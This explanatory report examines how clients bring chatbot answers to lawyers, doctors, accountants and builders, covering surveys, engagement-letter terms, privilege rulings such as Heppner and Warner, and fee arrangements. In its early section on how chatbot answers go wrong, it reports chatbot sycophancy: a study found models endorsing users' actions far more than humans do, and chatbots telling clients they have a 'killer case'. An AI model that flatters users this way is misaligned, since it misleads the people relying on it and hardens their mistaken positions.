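# When clients bring chatbot claims to their lawyers, doctors, accountants and architects

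## How often clients bring chatbot answers, and what they bring

Lawyers, doctors, accountants and architects advise on matters that most people cannot work out for themselves. They know the rules or the science, learn enough about a client's circumstances to apply them, and recommend what to do. The client can rarely check the advice. Anyone able to judge how a will was drafted or a scan was read would hardly need to pay for it, and the outcome is weak evidence of quality, since a client can lose a case despite sound advice and a bad tax return can go unnoticed for years. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality largely on trust. In practice, clients judge advisers by their licence, reputation and manner, and by what other people say about them.

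Clients have always brought their advisers the opinions of amateurs. In AAT Comment's *Should accountants be worried about AI this tax season?*, the British accountant Stephanie Marshall recalls years of clients opening with "my mate Dave down the pub says". Search engines then led clients to bring printouts too. A chatbot, meaning a general-purpose AI system that answers questions in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, lets clients type in their own facts and get back one fluent answer that appears to fit them. Shelley Burger, who runs the legal AI company LawY, contrasts this with a web search, which produced ten links and left the reader to reconcile them, in a sponsored Lawyers Weekly article, *Your AI-armed client isn’t the problem. How we respond might be* (2026). The client now arrives with what looks like competing advice on the same case, and is no better able to judge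 it than to judge the adviser's.

### How a chatbot answer goes wrong

A chatbot claim is a statement of law, medicine, tax or technical fact that a client got from a chatbot and brings to an adviser. It may be correct, but when it is wrong, the cause is often one of two well-known faults.

The first is hallucination, a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. A chatbot writes text that plausibly follows from the question, so it can produce a convincing case name whether or not the case exists. The owner of a family law firm told the Law Society Gazette that an unrepresented opponent's list of ChatGPT citations was "all rubbish".

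Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user's view or wishes. In a 2026 *Science* study cited by Burger, researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also found that people who used the models became surer they were right and less willing to negotiate. In Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas*, an American employment lawyer says of clients, "ChatGPT is telling them 'You got a killer case.'"

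Many of the cases that advisers report can be explained without either fault. The client left out a fact without knowing that it mattered, and the chatbot gave a reasonable answer to the question as typed. Simon Antonis, another of the accountants in AAT Comment, says that people who do not know what to ask will not notice such gaps. Advisers spend much of a first meeting asking about these missing facts.

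### What clients bring

Family lawyers describe some of the most elaborate material. Hatley (2026), in *When the client brings ChatGPT to the consultation*, recalls that people used to bring a few questions and perhaps a printed article to a first consultation, and says they now bring complete legal strategies, including custody proposals and agreements for dividing assets. A divorce lawyer told Washingtonian (2025) that clients had typed in their bank balance and their properties and asked ChatGPT what a good settlement would be. That question is hard to answer because family courts have wide discretion, and the same balance sheet can lead to different results in different families. A solicitor writing for Chambers complains that clients quote a chatbot on their likely outcome without understanding that it depends on judicial discretion. The lawyer who spoke to Washingtonian was less troubled,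 and acknowledged that a client's research occasionally turns up a helpful idea.

In medicine, the chatbot answers patients bring are typically about test results. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of August 2026, describes patients who upload laboratory results and imaging reports to a chatbot before they have seen a doctor. A laboratory report usually prints each value beside a normal range, but how much a value outside that range matters depends on the patient's history and medication. Mary Mulcahey, a sports medicine specialist in Illinois, said that chatbots often lack the clinical context to distinguish types of meniscus tear that need different treatment. In the most serious example, patients of Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, had used chatbot conversations to justify stopping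 cholesterol medication. Goldman also told the Journal that his reaction is "Then why are you here?" when patients hear a recommendation and say they will ask AI.

The tax case is more precise because the accountant saw the exchange. Darren Lewis, a partner in a firm in Oakville, Ontario, describes it in CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*. A business owner was convinced that a tax planning technique would work. When the firm asked where the idea came from, the owner showed them the prompt and the response, which was plainly about US tax rules. The plan was useless for a Canadian resident and could have caused problems with the tax filing. The owner had apparently not thought to name a country, and nothing suggests that the chatbot invented a rule.

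A second Canadian accountant in the same article, Moez Bawania, describes an error that would have been harder to catch. The owner of a newly incorporated business with $1 million in revenue had a chatbot sort the company's bank statements into income and expenses. The chatbot sorted them as anyone with only the bank feed would, but some of the payments, including ones to a leasing company and a property manager, were personal. The resulting tax estimate was thousands of dollars too low.

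Clients bring builders both specifications and prices from chatbots. *Artificial expectations* (2026), a feature in the spring issue of the Federation of Master Builders' *Master Builder Magazine*, opens with David Gutierrez, who runs a London building firm and heads the federation's London branch. A prospective client handed him a "very detailed four-page appendix for a tender", the package of documents on which builders base their prices. Gutierrez was impressed and asked whether an architect or engineer had written it. Halfway through the meeting, the client admitted that ChatGPT had generated it all from a few prompts. The client did not understand everything in it, and later apologised. The document would probably have cost the client more if Gutierrez had relied on it, because a builder who does so will price everything in it, including the terms the client cannot explain.

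Peter Atkins, a builder in Hertfordshire, told Master Builder Magazine that clients who used to quote prices from Google now send screenshots from ChatGPT, and that the figures are often wildly off. They tend to leave out a firm's overheads and margin. One of Gutierrez's clients called a meeting to dispute a quote for underfloor heating because of a ChatGPT figure. The client had not told the chatbot that the system needed five separately controlled zones, and accepted the quote once Gutierrez explained this. Another client overruled Gutierrez's heating engineer on ChatGPT's advice. The alternative failed, and the client paid the engineer to install what he had originally recommended, an extra accumulator (a vessel that stores water under pressure).

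We know how that last story ended, which is unusual. In most of these accounts, the adviser says the chatbot was wrong and nobody else has checked. The people telling them also have a reason to remember the failures. *AI as a Legal Advisor* (Evans, 2026) describes a more successful case. Evans, a law student at the University of Sussex, writes about a client of the university's law clinic who already knew her rights in a niche and complicated area of family law. She had evidently learned them from AI and wanted the clinic's perspective. A client like that gives an adviser nothing to correct, so the case makes a less interesting story for a trade magazine.

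### How common it is

The most widely quoted figures concern accountants. In the first two weeks of December 2025, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 500 accountants and bookkeepers in the UK and 500 in Canada for Dext, which sells bookkeeping software. Dext's *UK businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2025) reports that 72% of the UK respondents had seen more clients using AI output to question or challenge professional advice. Half knew of businesses that had lost money through incorrect AI advice, by overpaying, missing an allowance or incurring a penalty. The Canadian results, in Dext's *Canadian businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2026), were almost the same, at 70% and 50%.

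Both numbers are easy to misread. An accountant with two hundred clients has seen an increase even if there was only one such challenge in 2024 and three in 2025. CanadianSME, working from material that Dext supplied, reported that half of businesses had a loss, but the actual finding is far weaker: half of accountants know of at least one business that did.

In Dext's survey, 44% of accountants in each country who meet these mistakes spend up to three hours a month correcting them, and another 39% in the UK and 38% in Canada spend four to ten hours a month. The summary at the top of the UK release gives "4-10 hours per week", but this appears to be an error, since the body of the release and the Canadian figures are both monthly. The most common errors in the UK were misread rules on business expenses, which 46% of respondents reported, and wrongly claimed or charged VAT, which 41% reported.

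Ravical, a second vendor, asked a more useful question and got a similar result. Its *Accounting in the age of AI* reports that 54% of UK accountancy firms occasionally had to review or correct advice clients got from ChatGPT, and 20% frequently did. TechRadar's *SMBs are acting on financial advice from AI chatbots* reports that, in a Ravical-commissioned poll of 500 small and medium-sized UK businesses, 70% often or always act on AI advice before they consult their accountant. Practitioners who spoke to AAT Comment ahead of the January 2026 tax deadline were calmer. Marshall had seen no increase in questions about chatbot answers and suspected that people who ask a chatbot about tax often have no accountant. Sean Farnell, a partner in another firm, was starting to see AI answers but thought most clients still used Google.

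The research centre of the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner, which regulates lawyers in the Australian state of Victoria and has nothing to sell, surveyed more than 2,200 lawyers. *Who is really benefiting from the legal AI boom?* (Neilson, 2026) reports on the survey, and Burger's article gives the figures for lawyers who deal with clients. Two thirds of these lawyers had seen AI change how clients behave, almost half had met clients with inaccurate information, and four in ten had received AI-generated documents that needed correcting. Clients had used a chatbot's answer to dispute the advice of 37% of them, and only one in ten thought that clients now know more when they first come in. Georgie Rychner, the study's principal researcher, told Neilson that she was most surprised by the negative picture of relations between lawyers and clients.

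The 37% deserves more weight than Dext's 72% because it counts lawyers who have experienced a challenge, not lawyers who sense that challenges are becoming more common. It doesn't show whether the challenge happened once or every week. Burger lists family law, small business, immigration, insolvency, and wills and estates as the areas most affected, and notes that clients there tend to have little money and little legal experience.

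The numbers are lower in a survey of clients by the British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, which covered 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Hilborne (2026), in *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*, reports that a sixth had used a chatbot and 6% had used only a chatbot. Use ranged from 26% among those aged 18 to 24 to 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Some of the conversations that participants shared show them using a chatbot to check on a lawyer. One woman asked about a conveyancing solicitor who had verified a building's height on Google Maps, which she thought "very unprofessional".

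The best survey of the public is about health. KFF, an American health policy organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 US adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026, with a margin of error of three percentage points. KFF (2026) found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Nineteen per cent had used one to explain test results or a diagnosis, and the same share had used one to understand or compare treatments. A later KFF poll, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, found that 29% used one at least once a month.

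KFF's figures also give a rough upper limit on how many patients take a chatbot's answer to a doctor. Twenty-nine per cent of adults had asked a chatbot about their physical health, and 58% of those later followed up with a doctor or other provider. That is about 17% of adults in a year, and some of them will not have mentioned the chatbot.

The figures on doctors' own impressions also come from vendors. Tebra, which sells software to medical practices, polled 211 US healthcare providers in February 2026. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report* says that 38% of them reported patients regularly bringing ChatGPT summaries to appointments, and 37% said that patients had made serious health decisions based on ChatGPT's output before consulting them. Sixty-four per cent thought that patients' use of ChatGPT raises the risk of misinformation, but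 60% said that it helps explain medical terms. Similarly, Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* reports that 43% of clinicians said patients frequently arrive having done research with generative AI.

The evidence so far on building work comes from two builders, Gutierrez and Atkins. Their accounts show that clients do bring chatbot claims to builders, but not how often. Architects may well hear different claims, because they are usually involved earlier and draw up the design.

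### What the polls miss

Dext, Ravical, Tebra and Wolters Kluwer all sell products to the professionals they polled, and Dext's release contrasts general-purpose chatbots with specialist accounting tools, which Dext makes. The figures may still be accurate, but a company's commercial interest affects which questions it asks and which answers it puts in the headline. A company that put "losing money" in its poll's title was unlikely to ask how often the client had been right.

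The polls of advisers could not have shown how often chatbots are right, which requires accuracy tests. An accountant who reports a client's mistake was both a party to the disagreement and its judge. The accountant will usually have been correct, but a poll cannot separate those cases from the ones in which the adviser was out of date or had missed something.

Advisers also see a biased sample of chatbot answers. An accountant sees the wrong answer that leads to a bad VAT return, but not the right answer that leads a client to claim an allowance correctly, or the one that satisfies a client that the accountant's recommendation was sound. Few clients mention the chatbot, either. In a Tebra survey of patients, reported in EMARKETER's *69% of US adults turn to AI for second opinions*, 79% of those who had used AI after an appointment did not tell their provider. Advisers' reports therefore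 probably undercount chatbot use and overstate the share of answers that are wrong.

The headline of that last article also needs some caution. Its claim that 69% of American adults used AI for a second opinion after seeing a doctor is hard to reconcile with KFF's finding that only 32% used it for any health purpose in a year. KFF's number is safer because its sample was much more careful.

Better evidence may be on the way for law at least, since the Victorian research centre plans to survey clients next.

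### Why clients ask a chatbot

Among people in KFF's poll who had used AI for health, the most common major reason was wanting quick or immediate information, cited by 65%. Twenty-eight per cent said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider, which partly explains why lab results come up so often in doctors' accounts.

A smaller group of users turned to chatbots because of cost or difficulty seeing a provider, and many of them would otherwise have had no advice. Nineteen per cent of users said a major reason was that they could not afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. A third of users with household incomes below $40,000 cited cost.

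The same holds in tax and law. Balakrishnan (2026), in *Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop*, quotes Elizabeth Mulholland, head of the Canadian anti-poverty charity Prosper Canada, on how hard it is for people with modest incomes to get reliable tax advice. Paul Craig, who built a free tax chatbot, says the alternatives are a long wait on hold with the revenue agency or a large bill. JUSTICE found that people were taking common, stressful problems to chatbots, most of which legal aid does not cover.

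Some clients turn to a chatbot because they did not understand what their adviser told them. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans why they use chatbots for health, between 20% and 25% gave reasons such as understanding laboratory results or learning more about a treatment or a doctor's diagnosis. Short appointments presumably contribute, though Pew's data don't show whether the doctor was rushed or the subject was difficult. Chatbots will also repeat an explanation many times at any hour, which no practice offers.

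Some people also use chatbots to avoid embarrassment. Thirty-six per cent of KFF's users said that feeling more comfortable looking things up privately was a major reason. Bharathi Sandhu, a financial adviser in British Columbia who regularly corrects chatbot errors, told Balakrishnan that she understands why people want to avoid feeling judged by a human.

Clients also turn to chatbots out of distrust. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, roughly two in ten said a provider had ignored or dismissed them. TechRadar reported that most business leaders in the Ravical poll were dissatisfied with their current accounting services. The finding suits Ravical's interests, but it is plausible. Gutierrez, whose clients have disputed his quotes and overruled his engineer, blames cowboy builders for the distrust. He told Master Builder Magazine that his industry in the UK is neither licensed nor fully regulated,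 and that he doesn't blame consumers for wanting reassurance.

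## Agreeing at the outset how the client will use a chatbot

Many clients who consult a chatbot never mention it, so an adviser who wants to know has to ask. The best time is the first meeting, when the question can be a routine part of the intake form. It sounds like an accusation if the adviser first asks after a disagreement over the advice.

*More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026), a report in the American Bar Association's journal, describes two law firms that already raise the subject with clients at the outset. At Meyer Wilson Werning in Columbus, Ohio, clients had given their financial records to ChatGPT or Claude, and some had told the firm's lawyers what outcome to expect. The lawyers now ask at the start whether and how a client uses AI. Kompa Law, an employment firm in Ontario, discusses AI at intake, after clients wanted to bring legally invalid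 claims against managers or co-workers based on AI answers. Both firms now cover AI in their engagement letters, which set out an adviser's work, terms and fee. Two firms are too few to show a trend, and it is too early to know whether the new terms change what clients do.

### What the letter can cover

The letter can start by asking which chatbot the client uses, on what kind of account, and what they have already typed into it. The kind of account matters because a free version and an employer's business version may have different terms on who can see a conversation, and some judges have relied on those terms. If the client has pasted in something sensitive, the adviser should not tell them to delete it, because people who expect litigation generally have to preserve relevant documents, and deleting a conversation doesn't restore confidentiality.

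The most important thing for a lawyer's client to keep out of a chatbot is the lawyer's advice, including emails, drafts and meeting notes. The client may want to paste it in to ask whether the lawyer is right. Documents from the other side in a lawsuit are also risky to upload, because court orders often restrict their use. In one American case, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, the court barred the parties from uploading even non-confidential documents of this kind to open AI tools, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's survey of early rulings, *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* Clients should also leave out other people's personal details.

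In *What are the risks to architects and practices who use AI?* (Royal Institute of British Architects, 2025), the legal risk specialist May Winfield compares putting a practice's data into a public AI tool to putting it in "a publicly accessible box or forum". Depending on the tool, someone else may be able to extract a design with the right prompts. Winfield was warning architects about their own uploads, but the same risk arises when a client uploads the architect's drawings.

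A complete ban would probably backfire, because the adviser can't enforce it and a client who breaks it has a reason to hide what the chatbot said. It would also rule out some useful preparation. Ward (2026), in *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery*, describes clients who have used a chatbot to organise a long history of medical treatment or to turn confusing records into questions for their lawyer. An adviser can ask the client to use a chatbot to prepare a timeline, a list of questions with the most pressing first, or a one-page summary of what has happened and what the client wants. These tasks suit a chatbot because the client can check the results against what they already know, such as when the roof started leaking, whereas they can't tell whether a chatbot has the limitation period right.

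The adviser should also state in the letter whether they use AI on the client's matter and with what safeguards. A client who has to disclose their chatbot use can fairly expect the adviser to do the same.

For a small matter, a clause like this would be enough: "Please tell us if you use an AI chatbot on this matter. Ask us before you paste in our advice or anyone else's documents. If you send us an answer, include the question you typed. Our fee includes two hours of reading this material, and we will agree any further charge with you first."

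### How a client can lose privilege

Privilege is the legal right not to disclose communications with a lawyer, and some preparation for litigation, to an opponent or the court. American law divides it into two protections, which a chatbot can affect differently.

Under the test that the federal judge Jed Rakoff applied in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), attorney-client privilege covers a communication only if it is between a client and a lawyer, both intend it to be confidential and keep it that way, and its purpose is to get or give legal advice. A client can waive the privilege later, usually by showing the communication to an outsider.

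The work product doctrine protects material that someone prepares because they expect litigation, and this protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege. Showing the material to a friend normally doesn't waive it, because the protection is lost only if the material goes to an adversary or becomes substantially more likely to reach one. Uploading a document to a chatbot can therefore waive attorney-client privilege but leave work product protection intact.

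Suppose a tenant's lawyer writes to her about whether she can end her lease early. She pastes the letter into a free chatbot and asks whether the lawyer has missed anything. The letter was privileged when it arrived, but she may have waived that privilege if a court treats the chatbot company as an outsider. Work-product protection doesn't cover the letter, because the lawyer didn't write it in anticipation of litigation.

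English law has two similar protections. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client made to seek or give legal advice, and litigation privilege covers confidential communications made mainly for litigation that is under way or reasonably in prospect. Both depend on confidentiality, so an English court would also have to decide how uploading material to a chatbot affects it.

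### The American rulings

Bradley Heppner was a financial executive facing fraud charges. He had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of an investigation when he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not told him to do this. Some of what he typed came from them, and he later gave them the results. FBI agents who searched his home found about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

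Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection applied. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the privilege claim. Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. The purpose of the exchanges was a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said that he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but Rakoff thought the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work product claim failed because the lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner made them.

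A footnote in the ruling matters most for clients who use a chatbot to check on their lawyer. Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed was privileged, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On that view, a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a chatbot risks having to disclose the letter as well as the conversation about it.

Rakoff acknowledged that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, much as an accountant does when a lawyer brings one in to help with a case. A lawyer who wants a timeline from a client could therefore ask for it in writing, name the tool and say that the timeline is for the litigation. A specific request should carry more weight than a general permission in an engagement letter. But HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises clients to work this way, warns that even a lawyer's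 direction does not guarantee protection.

*Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in Michigan, was decided the other way in the same month. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* recounts that the plaintiff's relationship with her lawyer had broken down, and she was representing herself when the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI. She had used ChatGPT on her own initiative and called it a "drafting tool". Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand. In a passage quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, he wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that if uploading information waived work product protection, hardly any modern way of drafting would be safe. His reasoning depended on whether an adversary was likely to get the material, not on ChatGPT's privacy terms.

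In March 2026, Colorado magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell followed *Warner* in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), another employment case with a self-represented plaintiff. The judge noted that nearly all electronic communication passes through other companies' systems, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up their privacy. The plaintiff's work product was protected, but the judge ordered him to name any AI tool in which he had used confidential material from the case, and barred him from putting such material into mainstream tools such as the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

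The most useful decision for an adviser's client is from the Texas Business Court, because the party in that case had lawyers. *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* was a dispute over the buyout of a car dealership. *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product* (Martínez, 2026) describes the material as a party's personal ChatGPT conversations. Judge Grant Dorfman read them privately and protected most of them. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", so a party's own notes can qualify without a lawyer's direction. Dorfman also held that using ChatGPT did not in itself waive the protection. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the party had to produce the remaining pages and identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

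Baker Donelson suggests that the outcome depends on whether the chatbot user is also acting as their own lawyer. That fits *Warner* and *Morgan* but not *Tate*. The wording of the rules explains more of the rulings. The federal rule for civil cases, like the Texas one, protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, whereas Heppner's case was criminal. A client in a civil dispute therefore has a reasonable argument for protecting their own preparation. The tenant with the lease has a much weaker argument, because these rulings for litigants rest on work product.

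The law here is unsettled, since all of the decisions are from trial-level courts and none had been reviewed on appeal when Baker Donelson surveyed them in mid-2026. Heppner was later convicted, so an appeal could in principle take the question to a higher court.

### What critics say about Heppner

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the result. They argue that if Heppner had searched Google for defence strategies and given his lawyer the printouts, or talked to a knowledgeable friend, the searches and the talk would not have been privileged either. But they object to the reasoning about confidentiality. Rakoff had already found that Claude was not a lawyer and could have stopped there. By relying on a privacy policy, he cast doubt on documents that clients write or store with Google or Microsoft, whose terms are similar. In 2024,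 a federal appeals court held that Google's terms did not end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government.

They also argue that the ruling favours clients with money. A client who pays a legal interpreter $50 to $150 an hour, or a forensic accountant $300 to $500, can keep privilege while getting help to communicate with a lawyer. A client who uses a chatbot for the same task may lose privilege because of terms that few people read and no user can negotiate.

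Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, argued in the *Sedona Conference Journal* that a chatbot is not an interlocutor. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* argues that it is one, and that Rakoff's ruling seems to have got privilege right. Typing to a chatbot discloses something to someone only if it is more like talking to a person than writing in a word processor.

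Curl and Kshirsagar have the better argument on confidentiality, since a clause in a privacy policy is unlikely to change what a client expects. But a lawyer writing an engagement letter doesn't know which judge will read the client's conversations, so the lawyer has to plan for one who agrees with Rakoff.

### The remark in Munir

The English warning about ChatGPT came from a case about a solicitor's conduct, the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). The case dealt with two immigration matters together and is usually called *Munir*, after the second, but the warning arose in the first. Tahir Mohammed, an adviser at TMF Immigration Lawyers, had cited a case that did not exist. While explaining himself, he said he had also put his draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them, and had uploaded Home Office decision letters to summarise them. Mohammed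 had done this himself, not his clients, and he told the tribunal that he would now inform them.

The tribunal said that putting such letters into an "open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" was "to place this information on the internet in the public domain", which breached confidentiality and waived privilege. But it thought closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot were suitable for summarising. The Law Society Gazette points out that the tribunal used "open source" to mean public consumer tools. In software, the phrase means code that anyone may inspect and reuse.

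Taken literally, the remark is wrong, because an ordinary ChatGPT conversation isn't public on the web. In a critique titled *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Fields adds that nobody had argued the point, the tribunal heard no evidence about how the technology works, and the case was mainly about supervision. The High Court does not have to follow the remark.

Fields still advises keeping confidential material out of public chatbots. Fields's concern is whether the provider reserves the right to let a human see the data for training, safety review or sharing with others. A document uploaded to Copilot also leaves the firm's systems, but under business terms that keep it confidential. So Fields approves of the part of *Heppner* that Curl and Kshirsagar reject, and thinks it is the part most relevant to English law.

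Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, has taken a similar but more tentative position. According to Rozenberg's *Judging AI*, Birss thought that advice a litigant got from a public AI system might not be privileged, because such systems appeared not to be confidential. He thought privilege might still be available if a lawyer looked up the answer on a secure system.

The remark concerned lawyers, but its logic would apply to clients too. Privilege belongs to the client, so a court might more readily find that it was waived when the client chose to upload the letter than when a solicitor uploaded it without asking. Until a higher court decides, English clients should treat uploading a document to a public chatbot as showing it to an outsider.

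### Accountants, doctors and architects

Clients of other advisers usually have less privilege to lose. In England, the Supreme Court decided in 2013 that legal advice privilege does not cover tax advice from accountants. American law gives tax advisers a limited privilege that does not cover criminal cases. An accountant's letter about AI will therefore mostly deal with confidentiality, including matters such as keeping payroll records and staff names out of a free chatbot account.

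The exception is an accountant who is helping a lawyer with a dispute. The accountant's work may then have the same legal protection as the lawyer's, and the client may hold papers from both without knowing which are privileged. *Protecting Privilege in the Age of AI* (Hernandez, 2026) addresses tax professionals in this position, where lawyers and accountants share clients and all of them use AI. The two advisers should agree on one set of instructions for using chatbots, because a client given two sets may follow the looser one.

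Patients can do what they like with their own records, including uploading a blood test to a chatbot, because the duty of confidentiality binds the doctor. Few patients sign anything like an engagement letter, but a clinic can add a question about chatbots to its registration form and suggest that patients remove names and record numbers before uploading results. A dated list of symptoms and medicines is probably the most useful thing a patient can bring.

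Agreeing on chatbot use takes more care when a patient is also a claimant. In Ward's example, a woman injured in a car crash types the facts into ChatGPT before she meets her lawyer, and the defence later asks for all her communications with any AI platform about the claim. A doctor can't be expected to explain privilege, but her lawyer should do so at the first meeting.

An architect's client is most likely to need a warning about drawings, and about commercially sensitive tender prices from competing builders.

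### If the client and the adviser fall out

A client may later have a dispute with the adviser. Mondaq reports that American courts are increasingly willing to treat chatbot histories like any other electronic document, which a party may have to hand over if it is relevant. The leading rulings all involved a prosecutor or an ordinary opponent in litigation, so it is still unsettled how they would apply to a client suing a former adviser.

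Either side may have reason to want the conversations. If a client says that an accountant never mentioned a deadline, the log may show that the client asked a chatbot about it a month earlier. The log could also help the client by showing that they repeated the accountant's advice accurately and acted on it. The same questions apply to the adviser's own chatbot use.

Privilege protects a client less against their own lawyer than against a stranger. A client who sues a lawyer over advice generally can't stop the lawyer from using that advice in their defence. But chatbot conversations in which the client prepared the claim might count as work product under *Warner* or *Tate*.

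Going straight to the chatbot company for a client's conversations may not work. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York case decided the day after *Tate*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's whole ChatGPT account, and the judge quashed the subpoena. In fairness to the client, the engagement letter should say in a sentence that chatbot conversations about the matter may have to be disclosed in a dispute, including one with the firm.

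### What professional bodies tell their members

The Law Society of Northern Ireland recognises in its guidance that some clients already use AI for legal matters and that this could create risks for them and for their relationship with their solicitor. It says solicitors should be alert to this use "to ensure that it is positive and productive". The guidance doesn't tell solicitors what to ask clients or put in a letter, but it treats clients' use of AI as something that can go well. Accountants and doctors could adopt the same approach almost unchanged.

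The other guidance is mostly about what members do themselves. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice in 2026 after receiving 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year. According to Today's Conveyancer's *SRA cites hallucinations and client confidentiality concerns in AI warning note*, the notice covers solicitors' responsibility for their own work, repeats the *Munir* remark and adds that privilege "may be permanently waived". RIBA's note covers architects' data, copyright and insurance, but not clients who arrive with a chatbot's design or specification.

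Curl and Kshirsagar point out that the American Bar Association's two relevant ethics opinions also regulate the lawyer, even though the client used the chatbot in *Heppner*. They want bar associations to explain how lawyers can direct clients to use AI without losing privilege, and to make such advice part of a lawyer's job. Such guidance would be more useful than another warning about cases invented by chatbots.

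### Paying for the reading

Reading chatbot material takes time, and the letter should set out who pays for it. If a client agrees a fixed fee of £3,000 and then sends ten chatbot documents that each take 45 minutes to read and check, the extra work comes to seven and a half hours. At £200 an hour, that is £1,500, half the fee.

This is a demanding client. Most of the accountants in Dext's surveys estimated that they spend ten hours a month or less on corrections across all their clients. But an adviser needs to decide on a policy before the ten documents arrive. The table compares three policies, the last of which includes two hours of reading in the fixed fee.

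| Arrangement | Client's total bill | Reading the adviser absorbs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adviser absorbs all the reading | £3,000 | £1,500 |
| Adviser charges for every hour | £4,500 | £0 |
| Fee includes two hours, with the rest charged | £4,100 | £400 |

If the firm absorbs the cost of reading chatbot documents, it is easiest for clients to be open, because sending another document is free. But they also have no reason to be selective, and the adviser is likely to start skimming. If the firm raises its fees to compensate, clients who send no documents help pay for reading everyone else's.

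Hourly charging gives the adviser a reason to read each document properly, but it could cost the client £150 a document. Some clients will stop sending them. Others will present the chatbot's question as their own, so the adviser won't see what the client typed or what the chatbot left out. Clients with the least money will probably be the most likely to withhold documents.

A reading allowance is the best compromise for most fixed-fee work, as long as telling the adviser about a chatbot answer is always free. In the example, two hours covers only two documents and part of a third. The client could instead send a list of all ten, with a sentence on what each one says and how it differs from the advice. The adviser would pick the ones that could change the outcome and quote for any reading beyond the allowance. The client should not make this choice, because they may pick the longest document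 and leave out the one that mentions a missed deadline.

Doctors face the same problem in short appointments, where reading ten pages leaves little time for the examination. A clinic could ask patients to send one page in advance, with the chatbot's main suggestion and the question they most want answered.

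## Hearing the client out

Doctors have the most practice at responding to a client who brings in a chatbot answer, because patients were already bringing them internet printouts in 2000. Researchers have studied those appointments ever since, and *The Effect of Online Health Information Seeking on Physician-Patient Relationships* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2022) found 53 papers on the subject. There is much less research on the other professions, so lawyers, accountants and architects will mostly have to borrow from medicine.

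### What doctors learned from printouts

*The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care* (Murray, Lo and colleagues, 2003) surveyed 2,000 randomly chosen American physicians in the winter of 2000–01, and 1,050 replied. Eighty-five per cent had seen a patient bring internet information to an appointment. A random half of the sample answered detailed questions about the last time this happened, which produced data on 430 appointments. Asking about the latest case gives a fairer picture than asking for general impressions, since people tend to remember the worst cases.

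Most of these appointments went well enough. The physicians thought 90% of the patients wanted an opinion on what they had found, 31% wanted a change of medication, and 26% wanted a test. They judged the information at least somewhat accurate in 74% of cases. Thirty-eight per cent said it had improved their relationship with the patient, and only 8% said it had done harm. The most common complaint, made by 38%, was that the appointment had become less time-efficient.

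The harm was concentrated in the 17% of appointments in which the physician felt that the patient was challenging their authority.

| Physician's view of the appointment | Felt challenged | Did not feel challenged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relationship with the patient worsened | 35% | 3% |
| Appointment was less efficient | 71% | 32% |
| Quality of care worsened | 17% | 3% |
| Patient's health outcome worsened | 13% | 2% |

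Some of these patients also asked for something inappropriate, which could have harmed the relationship by itself. Murray and colleagues adjusted for that and still found that the odds of a worse relationship were about 15 times higher when the physician felt challenged. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 to 40.5, because there were only about 70 such appointments. Feeling challenged was also the only factor that independently predicted worse care.

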